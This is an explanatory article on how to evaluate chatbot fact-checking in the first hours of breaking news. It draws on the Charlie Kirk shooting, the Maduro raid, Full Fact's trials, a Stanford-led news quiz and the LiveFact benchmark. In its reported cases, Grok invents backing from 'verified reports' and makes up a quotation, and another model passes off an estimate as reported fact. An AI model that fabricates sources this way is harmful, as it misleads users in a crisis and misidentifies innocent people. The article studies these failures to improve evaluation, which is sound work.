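# Evaluating AI fact-checking during breaking news, before the truth is known

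## How chatbots check claims in the first hours of a crisis

AI fact-checking means using a chatbot to judge whether a claim, photograph or video is true. It is most visible on the social network X, where anyone can tag Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, beneath a post and ask whether the post is accurate. Mantzarlis (2026) estimated in *Who gets Grokked the most?* that tens of thousands of people do this every day. Others privately ask ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude or Perplexity the same kind of question.

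After an attack, a disaster or an arrest, many people ask chatbots to check claims at the same time, when there is the least evidence. Evaluating the answers means assessing whether they were accurate and suitably confident, and whether the chatbot withheld judgment when nobody could yet know the truth.

### Fact-checks and their verdicts

In journalism, a fact-check is an article that sets out the evidence on a factual claim and usually ends in a verdict. The American site PolitiFact rates claims on a six-point scale from True to Pants on Fire, its label for claims that are both false and ridiculous. A writer researches the claim and recommends a rating, and a panel of at least three editors decides (Adair 2013, *Principles of PolitiFact*). The Australian service AAP FactCheck uses seven verdicts, including "Unproven" for claims with too little evidence to decide (AAP FactCheck, *Verdicts*).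 The Social Media Lab notes in its survey of Covid-19 fact-checks that some fact-checkers use no ratings.

Some rating scales have a category for "nobody knows yet" and others don't, which is the important difference for breaking news. PolitiFact's six-point scale has no such category, so its editors must wait until the evidence supports a rating. A chatbot has to give some reply as soon as a user asks.

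### From question to reply

Suppose a user pastes in a rumour about an event that morning and asks whether it is true. The stored knowledge in the chatbot's language model comes from its training text and stops at a fixed date, the knowledge cutoff, so it includes nothing about the event. A useful answer therefore needs a web search, but the chatbot does not always run one. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, tells developers that whether the model searches can depend on the prompt. Searching uses computing power and slows the reply, so companies use automatic routing to select which questions trigger a search. They do not disclose how the routing works, as the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University pointed out in CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026).

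If the system searches the web, it first rewrites the question. In an example from OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, a researcher asks for the latest on drugs that target CCR8 for cancer, and ChatGPT sends a search provider the query "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025". After reviewing the results, it may send narrower queries. The rewriting matters for rumours because a query that uses a rumour's own words will tend to find pages that repeat it. The model then writes a reply from the retrieved pages and its stored knowledge, often with links. OpenAI warns users that search results and citations can be incomplete, outdated or incorrect, and advises them to open the cited page and check its date.

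*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well chatbots answer questions about facts already in print. Over fourteen days in February 2026, the researchers put 2,100 multiple-choice questions to six chatbots, drawing each question from a BBC article published that day in one of six languages. The best system, Gemini 3 Flash, answered 95.6% correctly, and three others passed 90%. When the researchers switched off web search, accuracy fell from 89–97% to 51–61% on questions with five options, where guessing would score 20%.

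Most of the chatbots' wrong answers came from problems with the search. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) reports the causes of all 1,497 errors, as sorted by three language models. In 38.8% of cases, the chatbot found nothing sufficiently relevant. In another 32.7%, it answered from a page on the same theme but with different facts. Chatbots that reached a correct source almost always extracted the right answer.

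The wording of the question also made a large difference. Suzgun and colleagues altered one detail in some questions, as a user who had misremembered a story might. Four leading models that had scored between 88% and 96% on the unaltered questions scored between 19% and 70% on the altered ones. A user who asks why the suspect did it, and names the wrong man, doesn't signal the doubt that a user signals by asking whether a rumour is true.

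These scores overstate the chatbots' abilities for two reasons. First, the chatbots were given answer options, and in a one-day comparison, accuracy was 16 to 17 points lower on average without them. Second, a BBC journalist had already published the answer to every question, so the test measured whether a chatbot could find a reported fact. In the first hours of a crisis, the answer may not have been reported yet.

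### What the first hours lack

On 10 September 2025 a gunman shot and killed Charlie Kirk, a conservative American activist, as he spoke at Utah Valley University. Michigan Public's *33 hours* (2025) sets out how the official account changed several times that afternoon. The bullet struck Kirk at 12:23 pm. At 12:48 the university sent an alert that a suspect was in custody. At 4:00 the state's governor said a "person of interest" was in custody, and at 4:21 the director of the FBI, Kash Patel, posted that the "subject" of the shooting was in custody. At 5:59 Patel posted that investigators had questioned the subject and released him. Police had detained two people that day, and a state official later said neither had ties to the shooting.

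Anyone who searched at half past four would have found a university, a governor and the head of the FBI apparently in agreement. Their agreement, which would ordinarily settle the matter, was much weaker evidence than it seemed because they were not independent sources on who had fired.

Officials did not name a suspect, Tyler Robinson, until 7 am on Friday, almost 43 hours after Charlie Kirk was shot. In the meantime, users of X named suspects of their own. Each repost of a wrong name gives a search engine another page to return, so a system that treats repetition as confirmation will rate the name as more likely to be right as the rumour spreads. Some of the repetition may be deliberate. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, warned in a report quoted in The Star's *False AI 'fact-checks' stir online chaos after Kirk assassination* that networks of malign actors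 sometimes seed the web pages that chatbots now draw on. It also found that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims at nearly double the rate of a year earlier, and said a key reason was that they now declined fewer questions.

Professional fact-checks usually come too late for the first people who ask, though sometimes only slightly. A PolitiFact article on the false suspects lists among its sources a check by another site, Lead Stories, dated the day of the shooting. Lead Stories reported in its headline that the photograph of one accused man did not match the suspect and that nobody had yet released an identity. Errors can continue even after a check is published. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, got misinformation from several models both before and after it had written about the claims.

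### Two opposite errors

The man in that photograph was Michael Mallinson. X users had named him as the suspect, and some asked Grok whether the claim was true. Grok replied that he was the alleged suspect, "Based on verified reports from CNN, NYT, and Fox News". NewsGuard's *After Kirk Assassination, AI ‘Fact Checks’ Spread False Claims* (2025) established that there were no such reports. Mallinson, a 77-year-old retired banker, lived in Toronto and was there at the time. CBS News counted ten Grok posts that misidentified the suspect before officials released Robinson's name. It also found that Google's AI Overview, the summary that appears above some search results, had presented the last person to ask Kirk a question as the man the FBI was looking for.

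Grok also denied true information about the same event. CBS News found a dozen instances, on the day after the killing, in which Grok's posts described Kirk as alive, and Grok dismissed genuine video of the shooting as a "meme edit". The clearest case of a chatbot denying a real event came four months later.

In the early hours of 3 January 2026, American forces seized Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela, in Caracas. They reached his compound at 1:01 am Eastern time and were back over water by 3:29, according to the military's account in Fortune (2026). A little before 9 am, WIRED asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and the AI search service Perplexity, why the United States had invaded Venezuela and captured its leader. Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* (2026) reproduces much of the result. ChatGPT's answer began "That didn't happen"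 and blamed the user's confusion on sensational headlines and misinformation. Perplexity answered that the premise was "not supported by credible reporting or official records". Claude and Gemini answered correctly, and news organisations had already published accurate reports by then, as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus noted in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*.

WIRED called the wrong answers expected behaviour, because the training data of the ChatGPT version it used ended in September 2024. The Tow Center disagreed and blamed inconsistent decisions about when to search. When its staff asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, they got a correct answer drawn from the web, and OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days. A Perplexity spokesman gave WIRED a related explanation, saying that the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and used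 less computing on it. Marcus, who found ChatGPT's answer already corrected a couple of hours after WIRED's test, suspected that OpenAI had patched the problem by hand. The published evidence is too limited to show whether the cause was a patch or inconsistent handling, since it consists of single questions asked at different times. Asking the same question many times within a few minutes would help, because inconsistent handling should produce mixed answers and a patch should produce a lasting change.

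Suzgun and colleagues wanted chatbots to challenge questions that assume something untrue. The Maduro case also shows a difficulty with this: a model that has not searched cannot distinguish a true but astonishing event from a false premise, and ChatGPT and Perplexity challenged the true event.

Neither case shows how often chatbots fail. After the Kirk shooting, reporters looked for bad answers and found them, but did not count the good ones. A Google spokesperson told CBS News that the vast majority of queries about the shooting returned accurate responses, which nobody outside the company could confirm from a list of failures. Mantzarlis strongly advises against relying on Grok for any one fast-moving story, but adds that its assessments may be more right than wrong at scale. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) describes a joint test by the American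 broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard. Popular chatbots mostly debunked false narratives from China, Iran and Russia, though the testers already knew these narratives were false when they asked about them.

### Right by luck, wrong with good reason

Ground truth means the settled facts against which an evaluator eventually marks an answer. The afternoon of the Kirk shooting shows why evaluators need more than ground truth.

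Suppose two chatbots are asked at 4:30 pm to check the claim "the person who shot Charlie Kirk is in custody". The first searches, finds statements by the governor and the FBI director, and replies that the claim is true. The second does not search. Its stored knowledge contains no shooting of Kirk, so it replies that the claim is false. The gunman was still at large, so the second chatbot's verdict matches the ground truth and the first's does not. But the first chatbot had good grounds for its verdict. The second was right only by luck, since it would also have denied that anyone had shot Kirk.

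Judging the first chatbot fairly requires an evidence cutoff, a time after which new information doesn't count toward what it could have known. Here the cutoff is 4:30 pm, so Patel's correction at 5:59 doesn't count. PolitiFact applies a similar rule to politicians. Adair writes that it bases its rulings on the information available when a statement was made.

Even with only the information available before the cutoff, a better answer than a flat "true" would have been to say who had announced what and call the claim likely. The governor had said only "person of interest", which is weaker than Patel's wording, and first reports of arrests are often wrong. If the model had also given a probability, such as 80%, a single claim would not be enough to test whether that figure was right. Testing it requires many claims, because a model is calibrated if about 80% of the claims it gives an 80% chance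 of being true turn out to be true.

Restraint means withholding a verdict until the evidence justifies one, and then giving it. On Wednesday evening, the proper answer about Mallinson was that no authority had named a suspect and no credible report pointed to him. By 9 am on the day of the Maduro raid, an answer that the reports remained unconfirmed would have been less harmful than ChatGPT's denial, but still too cautious.

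It can be hard to tell from a single reply whether a chatbot is being suitably careful or too timid. In September 2026, several chatbots assessed the same altered photograph from a White House dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. Grok repeatedly identified it as authentic, ChatGPT and Gemini rejected it, and Microsoft's Copilot cited insufficient evidence, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Defends a Fake State Dinner Photo as Real* (2026). Copilot's reply was sensible if a search at the time could find nothing decisive, but too timid if the original photograph was easy to find. The rejections by ChatGPT and Gemini suggest that decisive evidence was available, though they may have been guesses.

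### The answer comes before the answer key

Evaluators have to wait for the facts before they can mark a chatbot's replies, and the wait differs from claim to claim. Patel's announcement of an arrest stood for 98 minutes. Officials did not name a suspect until Friday morning, and a court must decide whether Robinson is guilty. Some rumours about an attacker's motives are never confirmed or disproved.

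Chatbot answers can change or disappear quickly. The false AI Overview about Kirk's questioner was gone by Friday morning. A post in which Perplexity's X account called the shooting a "hypothetical scenario" was later deleted. ChatGPT denied that the Maduro raid had happened, then gave a correct answer within hours. Anyone who wants to measure what chatbots told people in those hours has to save the answers at the time, before it is known which were right.

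## Collecting claims and answers while an event unfolds

In a live evaluation, researchers record a model's answers while an event is unfolding and grade them once the facts are known. The results depend heavily on where the questions come from. Some researchers save people's real conversations with a chatbot. Fact-checkers have asked chatbots about claims they were about to write up, and a Stanford-led team turned each day's news articles into quiz questions.

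### Saving real exchanges

Grok answers in public, so anyone with a monitoring tool can collect its answers. *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025), by the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) at the Atlantic Council think tank, examines Grok's posts from 12 to 15 June 2025, when Israel and Iran began exchanging strikes. Grok published about 450,000 posts in those days. The researchers collected those in English, Arabic and Spanish, then used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to pick out nearly 130,000 about the conflict, including posts that only alluded to it. In almost half of these, Grok addressed misinformation or checked a claim.

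DFRLab concluded that Grok was inconsistent after closely examining a few widely seen posts. It did not check those 130,000 posts for accuracy. Under one widely seen post, an AI-generated video of a wrecked airport, users tagged Grok 353 times and received 312 replies. Grok sometimes confirmed and denied the destruction within the same minute. X later attached a Community Note, a correction that volunteers write and that appears only if other volunteers rate it helpful. Before the note appeared, 31% of Grok's replies accepted that the video showed damage at Tel Aviv's airport.

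Grok was much more consistent about a claim that the Iranian general Esmail Qaani was an Israeli agent and safe in Israel. In more than 170 replies, it said that it could not verify this. Millions of people had seen both posts, and neither shows how Grok handled the thousands of smaller claims in the collection.

Saved exchanges contain real questions, including the typos, the loaded wording and the thread above the question, and the answers come from the product that people use. But the researcher can't see what the chatbot searched for and can't hold the wording constant, so some of the variation in the 312 airport replies may come from differences in how people asked. The method also misses everyone who asks ChatGPT or Gemini in private.

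### Asking just before a fact-check appears

From February 2026, when Full Fact's reporters were about to publish an article on a claim, they drafted a neutral question that a reader might ask about it. They put the question to ChatGPT, Grok and three versions of Gemini, and asked again after the article came out. In the first round, the models could not yet find the finished article online, but the reporters had already done their research and could mark the answers at once.

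Full Fact identified 39 major errors in the first five months. Its published list has 33 entries from before publication and six from after. An entry often covers several models that failed on the same claim, so the early entries contain about 60 wrong answers. Twenty-seven of the 33 early entries concern photographs or video.

Five of the six later entries are errors that survived publication:

- Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro still accepted a fake image of Earth from the Artemis II mission.
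- Gemini 3.1 Pro still called real footage of a 2020 market fire AI-generated.
- Gemini 3.1 Pro also still assigned a video of a September 2025 march to May 2026.
- Grok still accepted an AI-generated video of a protest.
- Grok also still accepted a fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant.

Grok made the sixth error while correcting an earlier one. It had invented a quotation from Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York. After Full Fact published its article, Grok corrected the quotation but denied that Mamdani was the mayor. An evaluator who graded only the original claim would have recorded an improvement and missed the new error.

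Other answers did improve, and some of the corrected replies cited Full Fact's articles, which is good evidence that the articles helped. Without such a citation, a better second answer may be due to chance. If a model wrongly accepts a fake in 31% of its replies, as Grok did with the airport video, and nothing changes before it is asked again, 69% of the second replies that follow a wrong first reply will still be right. Full Fact does not report asking each model several times at each stage, which would have separated correction from chance.

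It also doesn't give the total number of questions asked, so we can't calculate an error rate from the 39 errors. Errors on 33 claims would be a terrible record out of 50 claims but a fairly good one out of 500.

OpenAI objected that Full Fact had used the application programming interface (API), through which other software sends questions to a model, and so had not tested the ChatGPT that consumers normally use. It added that the prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the image or video files. Google also objected to the use of a developer channel and said the Gemini models were out of date. It said that when it retested the claims on the Gemini website, "they were consistently debunked". X did not reply about Grok's errors.

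OpenAI's point about links is serious because most of the listed errors involve pictures. A model that can't open a link has to rely on the question and search results instead of examining the picture. Still, the answer should make clear that the model has not seen the picture, and several of these models identified fake pictures as real.

Google's objections are weaker. Full Fact described Gemini 3.1 Pro as part of Google's most recent generation, and the model appears in seven of the early entries and two of the later ones. Google also ran its retest after Full Fact had contacted it, when the fact-checks were already online. The retest therefore can't show how the Gemini website would have answered before the fact-checks were published.

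The objection about the API is harder to assess. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical prompts to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through the API and the chatbot interface, using nine standard tests of abilities such as reasoning and of faults such as social bias and flattery. Accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher on average through the API. If the same were true of fact-checking, Full Fact's method would have slightly overstated the models' accuracy. It may not be, because the researchers switched web search off or, for Gemini, told the model not to use it, and in breaking news the decision to search matters most. Their result does rule out assuming that the consumer product generally performs better.

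Testing a consumer chatbot directly is slow, and imitating it through the API is difficult. *Challenges of Auditing* (2026), which concerns health questions, points out that companies don't publish all of their chatbots' settings, so researchers can't fully reproduce the consumer versions.

### Writing questions from the day's news

Suzgun and colleagues automated question writing to produce 150 questions a day, whereas fact-checkers can produce only a few. From 9 to 22 February 2026, their software collected the top fifteen articles from each of six regional BBC services. Gemini 3 Flash then wrote 25 questions per region each day. Each question asked for a detail such as a figure, a place or a quotation, and included four plausible wrong answers. Six chatbots received the questions in parallel, usually at about 3 pm local time.

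Only two chatbots scored below 90%, GPT-5 (85.0%) and the older GPT-4o mini (69.0%). When the researchers removed the answer options for a day, average accuracy fell from 86.9% to about 71%, but the ranking of the models stayed the same.

All six models did worst in Hindi, averaging 79.3%, against 88.9% to 91.3% in the other five regions. Stanford HAI puts the error rate of the five stronger models at about 16% in Hindi and 5–8% elsewhere. The models wrote fluent Hindi, but their searches often returned English pages with different details. For example, one model was asked what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian. It found an English-language industry site and answered 10%, but the BBC Hindi article gave 7%.

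Part of the gap may come from the design. All the queries came from servers in the United States, which may have skewed the search results towards English, and BBC Hindi carried more of the local stories on which models do poorly in any language. The result is still a reason not to test breaking news only in English, since the earliest reports of an earthquake or a riot are often in the local language.

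Most errors came from the search, but models also inferred answers they had not found. After a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, one question was when a town councillor had learned that his wife was safe. The BBC had reported that he heard nothing until after 5 pm. Gemini 3 Pro did not find this report and estimated 3:30 pm from the start and approximate length of the school's lockdown. In a crisis, readers could easily mistake such an estimate for a reported fact.

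Each altered question contained a false premise. One asked about the six survivors of an avalanche near Lake Tahoe, and one of its options exactly matched the BBC's description of the nine victims. The altered questions had a sixth option, "Insufficient information to answer", and the researchers describe a final answer as correct if the model abstains. They also recorded whether the model pointed out the false premise anywhere in its reply.

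| Model | Pointed out the false premise | Gave a correct final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80% | 55% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 78% | 46% |
| Grok 4 | 59% | 70% |
| GPT-5 | 36% | 19% |

Claude's replies often warned of the problem but still gave a wrong final answer. An evaluator who saved only the final answer would miss these warnings, while judging models only by their warnings would rank Grok too low. The figures come from 100 English questions per model over four days, so they only roughly indicate how often users would be misled.

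Writing questions this quickly can produce faulty answer keys. The researchers corrected four and left some doubtful ones in place. One doubtful key followed the BBC's statement that a television drama averaged "about six million viewers". Grok lost the mark for choosing five million, although a weighted average of the ratings came to 4.95 million. Gemini 3 Flash both wrote the questions and finished first, but its lead over Grok was less than a point, too small to mean much. The team also wanted to give the questions to human readers but could not organise that in time.

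The marking rules for the test without answer options counted "I could not find" as wrong, because a BBC article already contained every answer. That is fair when the fact has been published, but in the first hours of a crisis the same reply may be the best one available, and it would still be marked wrong under these rules.

The method also treats whatever the article reported as correct. On the afternoon of the Kirk shooting, a chatbot asked a question drawn from an accurate report of Kash Patel's announcement would have been marked correct for answering that the subject was in custody. An evaluator could adapt the method by drawing questions from sentences in which reporters say what nobody knows yet. If an article says that police have not named a suspect, the question is who the suspect is, and the right answer is that police have not named one.

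Full Fact's trial has a milder form of the same limitation, because its reporters asked their questions when they were ready to publish and so had already found enough evidence for an article. Of the three methods, only saving real exchanges reliably captures claims that nobody can yet confirm or refute.

### Which claims end up in the sample

Claims taken from published fact-checks will be mostly false, because fact-checkers write mostly about false claims. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, cite figures showing that only 11% of PolitiFact's articles, and 29% of those on the similar site Snopes, rate the claim true or mostly true.

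The claims that users ask about are more evenly divided between true and false. Wack and Warren sampled 47,899 requests to Grok from January and February 2026 that contained phrases such as "is this true". Of the posts that Grok judged either true or false, it judged 51.4% true. Grok's verdicts are not ground truth, but when the researchers put 600 of the cases to Perplexity, it agreed with 84% of the "true" verdicts and 80% of the "false" ones, among the claims it could resolve.

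The mix of true and false claims in a test can greatly change a chatbot's score. Suppose a chatbot rejects 90% of false claims but accepts only half of true ones. If 11% of the claims in a test are true, it scores about 86%. If half of them are true, it scores 70%. ChatGPT rejected a true claim when it denied the Maduro raid, and a test built from fact-checks would include few true claims that could reveal similar errors. Evaluators can avoid the problem by reporting error rates for true and false claims separately.

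Viral claims can get different answers from typical ones because a popular post is more likely to have a Community Note or a news article for the chatbot to find. An obscure post may never get either. In Wack and Warren's sample, posts with at least one note, whether or not it was shown, made up 15.6% of the posts but had 33.6% of the likes. In the airport case, Grok began citing the note within about a minute of its earliest known appearance and became more accurate, although it still made some errors.

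Counting requests instead of posts also gives popular posts more weight. When Wack and Warren counted each request separately, the share that Grok judged true fell from 51.4% to 46.9%, presumably because users asked repeatedly about some of the false posts. Counting requests shows what the average user was told, while counting posts shows how the chatbot handles a range of claims. Evaluators should state which method they used, since a single fake with 312 replies could dominate a count of requests.

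Posts also disappear. By August 2026, about six months after the requests, 11.5% of the posts in Wack and Warren's collection had been deleted, hidden or removed. The losses are probably not random, because people have a reason to delete posts that turn out to be false or embarrassing. *Asking Grok* (2026) started with 452,045 replies and kept 169,137 complete exchanges, partly because some posts were no longer available. Filtering removes more material. For example, *@GrokSet* (2026) dropped threads with fewer than two turns.

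Some of the requests are not real questions. People sometimes tag Grok to mock the person who posted, for example. Wack and Warren used Claude to sort the requests, and it classed 24.4% as rhetorical or as containing no question. Excluding them hardly changed the share of true verdicts, but it could matter more in a study of tone or confidence.

Evaluators can best protect the test by choosing the claims before anyone knows which are true. They could draw posts at random from those that users asked about in the first hour, add some from outside X, and save everything immediately. The list should then stay fixed, because dropping the claims that nobody settled would remove the cases in which a chatbot most needed to withhold judgment.

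### What to save with each answer

For each answer, the record should include the time, the exact prompt, the model version, the search results and any attached media. It should also include answers from repeated runs of the same question.

The time needs to be exact to the minute and include the time zone. A record dated only "10 September" could not show whether a chatbot repeated Patel's claim of an arrest before or after he withdrew it.

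The prompt includes the user's question and everything else the model received. Suzgun and colleagues began each question with the date, which most users would not do. Including the date suggests to a model that the event may be recent. Companies also add their own instructions, called a system prompt. Grok's published system prompt stated that it had "no strict knowledge cutoff". Claude's included a cutoff date and an instruction to say that it often can't know about later events. Such instructions could affect whether a model searches or answers that it doesn't know, but Suzgun and colleagues could not isolate their effect. Where the system prompt is secret, the evaluator can at least record the product, account type and settings.

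A product name such as "ChatGPT" is too vague to identify a model. Suzgun and colleagues list exact identifiers, such as "grok-4-0709", whereas Full Fact used ChatGPT 5 and Grok 4 without specifying which model. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), a study of chatbot interfaces, warns that companies make many updates silently, so even a model with an exact name can change during a study. Repeating a few fixed questions every day would help reveal such a change.

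The search results show whether a wrong answer came from a bad source or from a misreading of a good one. Saving a copy of each page at the time is safer than saving only the link, because news pages change as a story develops. The Gemini models in Suzgun and colleagues' study also cited redirect links that the researchers' software could not trace to the original pages. The saved copies later help establish what a careful reader could have known at that moment. If the product hides its search results, the evaluator can run a separate search at the same minute and label the results as a substitute.

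For images and video, the record should include the file itself and how the model received it. A link, a screenshot and an original file can each produce a different answer, as OpenAI's objection to Full Fact shows. A saved copy also remains available if the post is deleted.

Repeated runs show how much an answer varies. Wang and colleagues asked every question five times, each time in a fresh chat, and sent the prompts to all the systems within seconds of one another. They then measured how often two runs of the same question were both right or both wrong. If a model has a probability p of answering correctly on each run, the expected agreement is p² + (1 − p)², which is 82% when p is 0.9 and 50% when p is 0.5. A model that is always wrong scores 100%, the same as one that is always right, so agreement is hard to interpret without accuracy.

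Five runs may still be too few. If a chatbot accepts a fake in 31% of its replies and the runs are independent, a single run will miss the problem 69% of the time, five runs about 16%, and ten runs about 2%. Where they could, Suzgun and colleagues reduced the variation by setting the temperature (the randomness in a model's choice of words) to zero. That makes a study easier to repeat but hides differences that ordinary users would see.

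Full Fact has since made repetition part of its method. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026), its staff asked leading models the same questions every day for ten weeks and marked the answers to 22 of them by hand. One of the five criteria is whether a model gives materially the same answer over time. In *A benchmark for AI to build trust*, the charity promises to publish the results in full, which would address the missing total in its trial. The questions cover lasting subjects such as voter ID and asylum support, where an answer that changes overnight is usually a fault. During a crisis, the evidence may also change overnight, so repeated runs need to be minutes apart.

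The record should also include failures. Wack and Warren recovered Grok's replies to only 75.3% of the requests they collected, and they caution that a missing reply does not prove that Grok didn't answer. A blank in the spreadsheet could mean an outage, a reply that the software failed to collect, or a deliberate refusal to give a verdict, and only a refusal is evidence of restraint.

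## Marking answers against the evidence then and the truth later

Once the answers are saved, an evaluator needs two labels for each claim. The evidence label is the verdict that the evidence available at the cutoff justified, and in breaking news it is often "cannot yet be determined". The outcome label is the verdict that later proved correct. Using only outcome labels would reward lucky guesses, but the evaluator still needs them to find cases where the evidence itself was wrong.

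### Justified or not, right or wrong

A verdict can turn out right or wrong whether or not the evidence at the time justified it. The Kirk shooting and the Maduro raid provide examples of all four combinations.

| | Proved right | Proved wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Justified at the time** | "True", on the morning of the raid, to the claim that American forces had captured Maduro | "True", at 4:30 pm, to the claim that Kirk's killer was in custody |
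| **Not justified at the time** | "False", to the same custody claim, from a chatbot that had not searched and knew of no shooting | "True", to the claim that Michael Mallinson was the suspect |

Marking answers only by outcome gives the chatbot that knew of no shooting as high a mark as the one that found the news about Maduro. The first chatbot habitually denies startling events, so it will keep earning marks while most startling claims are hoaxes, but it will be wrong as soon as one is real.

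Marking by outcome alone would also penalise the chatbot that believed the custody claim. A chatbot that learned from this to dismiss official announcements would wrongly reject many accurate ones. But if a chatbot's justified verdicts often prove wrong, the evaluator has probably set the standard of evidence too low.

Many evidence labels depend on what sourcing the evaluator requires. If a named official's statement about his own agency's investigation is enough, the evidence label for the custody claim at 4:30 pm is "true". If the evaluator requires a second, independent source, the label is "cannot yet be determined", and the chatbot's unqualified "true" is unjustified as well as wrong. Either rule is defensible, but the evaluator has to choose one before learning the outcome, because anyone who knows that Patel withdrew his claim will easily see how weak the evidence was. For the same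 reason, the people who assign evidence labels should see only the pages saved before the cutoff, and ideally should not know how the story ended.

An answer that gives no verdict (an abstention) is neither right nor wrong under the outcome label. It is correct under the evidence label if the evidence available at the time could not settle the claim, and wrong if it could.

### LiveFact's two keys

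*LiveFact* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) presents a fact-checking test that uses both kinds of answer key. Each day in November 2025, the researchers' software collected the main stories from the "World" section of Google News. Removing duplicates and minor items left 737 events. The researchers searched for coverage of each event and sorted it by date into three cumulative sets: everything published up to three days before the headline, up to the day of the headline, and up to three days after it. The sets contain 25,064 items, about 34 per event.

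OpenAI's o4-mini then read each event's headline and evidence and wrote claims of three kinds, labelled Real, Fake and Ambiguous. The test has 4,392 claims, divided almost equally among the three labels. A model taking the test receives a claim, a short note on the people and organisations involved, and one of the evidence sets. It answers with one of the three labels. The researchers also run a version with invented names to detect answers that a model has memorised.

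The paper has two modes for marking answers. Classification Mode uses the outcome label, which is the same for all three dates. Inference Mode uses an evidence label, which stays "Ambiguous" until a human expert could reach the correct verdict from the evidence supplied. In the paper's formulas, a model gives one answer for each claim and date, and the modes differ only in the label used to mark it.

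The Inference Mode labels shift as evidence arrives:

| Evidence up to | Real | Fake | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three days before the headline | 346 | 348 | 3,698 |
| The day of the headline | 1,404 | 1,390 | 1,598 |
| Three days after the headline | 1,460 | 1,443 | 1,489 |

The number of "Ambiguous" labels falls by 2,209 between the first date and the last, with 2,100 of that drop coming by the end of the headline day.

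### What the scores reward

At the earliest date, 84.2% of the labels are "Ambiguous", so a program that always answered "Ambiguous" would score 84.2%. None of the 18 models in the main comparison did as well. The best, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, scored 82.8%. Xu and colleagues got a similar result when they repeated the test with eight models on 4,222 claims from December 2025. Always answering "Ambiguous" would have scored 83.7% at the earliest date, and the best model again scored 82.8%.

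The researchers foresaw this problem and also report macro-F1, a measure that gives rare labels as much weight as common ones. It starts from two quantities for each label. Precision is the share of the model's uses of a label that are correct, and recall is the share of the claims with that label that the model finds. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

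Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for the three labels. The program that always answers "Ambiguous" has a precision of 0.842 and a recall of 1 on that label, which gives an F1 of 0.914. It never uses the other two labels, so it scores zero on both, and its macro-F1 is about 30 out of 100. Qwen3-32B scores 60.9 because it also recognised many of the claims that the early evidence had settled.

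The table gives Inference Mode results for five models and the constant answer, in per cent except for macro-F1.

| Model | Accuracy, three days before | Macro-F1, three days before | Accuracy, headline day | Accuracy, three days after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "Ambiguous" | 84.2 | 30.5 | 36.4 | 33.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.8 | 60.9 | 71.5 | 71.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.7 | 64.2 | 76.3 | 77.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 78.7 | 60.3 | 50.2 | 50.1 |
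| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 66.7 | 54.5 | 79.5 | 82.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 23.7 | 33.5 | 66.9 | 69.4 |

Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, is 38 percentage points more accurate at the earliest date in Inference Mode than in Classification Mode. Xu and colleagues call this difference the "reasoning gap" and describe models with a large one as "uncertainty aware". But Llama-3.1-8B gets only half the answers right once the evidence exists. Much of its early score may come from a general tendency to answer "Ambiguous", which is usually correct at that date and much less often correct afterwards.

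The reasoning gap can't rule this out, because always answering "Ambiguous" produces an even larger gap of almost 51 points, with 84.2% in Inference Mode and 33.5% in Classification Mode. A better sign of restraint is withholding a verdict early and then giving the right one later. Of the models in the table, GPT-5.2 comes closest to doing this. Llama-3.3-70B, a larger Meta model, did reasonably well later, but it gave verdicts on most claims before there was any basis for them.

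The choice of answer key also changes which model ranks first. LiveFact's overall ranking averages twelve scores, six from each mode, and Qwen3-235B-A22B leads GPT-5.2 by 72.4 to 71.5. Two of the twelve measure how well a model guessed the eventual verdict from evidence published three days before the headline. Xu and colleagues warn that a high score on these two often reflects bias or guessing, but they include both in the average. On the six Inference Mode scores alone, GPT-5.2 leads by 76.0 to 74.0.

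All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence of how the best current systems perform. The problems with the marking would also affect tests of newer models.

### What LiveFact leaves out of the first hours

LiveFact has no example of a verdict that was justified at the time and later proved wrong. Its evidence label is either the final verdict or "Ambiguous", because evidence counts as sufficient only if an expert could reach the *correct* judgment from it. If the custody claim about Kirk's killer were in LiveFact with a 4:30 pm cutoff, it would be labelled "Ambiguous" however convincing the officials had sounded, and a model that believed them would get the same mark as one that made up an arrest.

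The dates are also too far apart. Patel's announcement and his correction came on the same day, so a model given the headline-day set would read both together. Xu and colleagues considered using minutes but found that most web pages give only a date, and feared that pages with unreliable times would let later information into earlier sets. Those are good reasons to use dates in a test that has to run every month, but doing so means LiveFact can't measure how a model behaves in the first few hours.

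The earliest set of evidence predates the event, but nobody can ask whether a rumour about an explosion is true three days before the explosion. The closest real situation is a chatbot that has not searched and so has no evidence of what its user is describing, as when ChatGPT denied the Maduro raid. Testing this is useful, but it differs from testing how a model weighs conflicting early reports. The earliest evidence was still enough to settle 694 claims, presumably because many headlines concern stories that had already been running for days.

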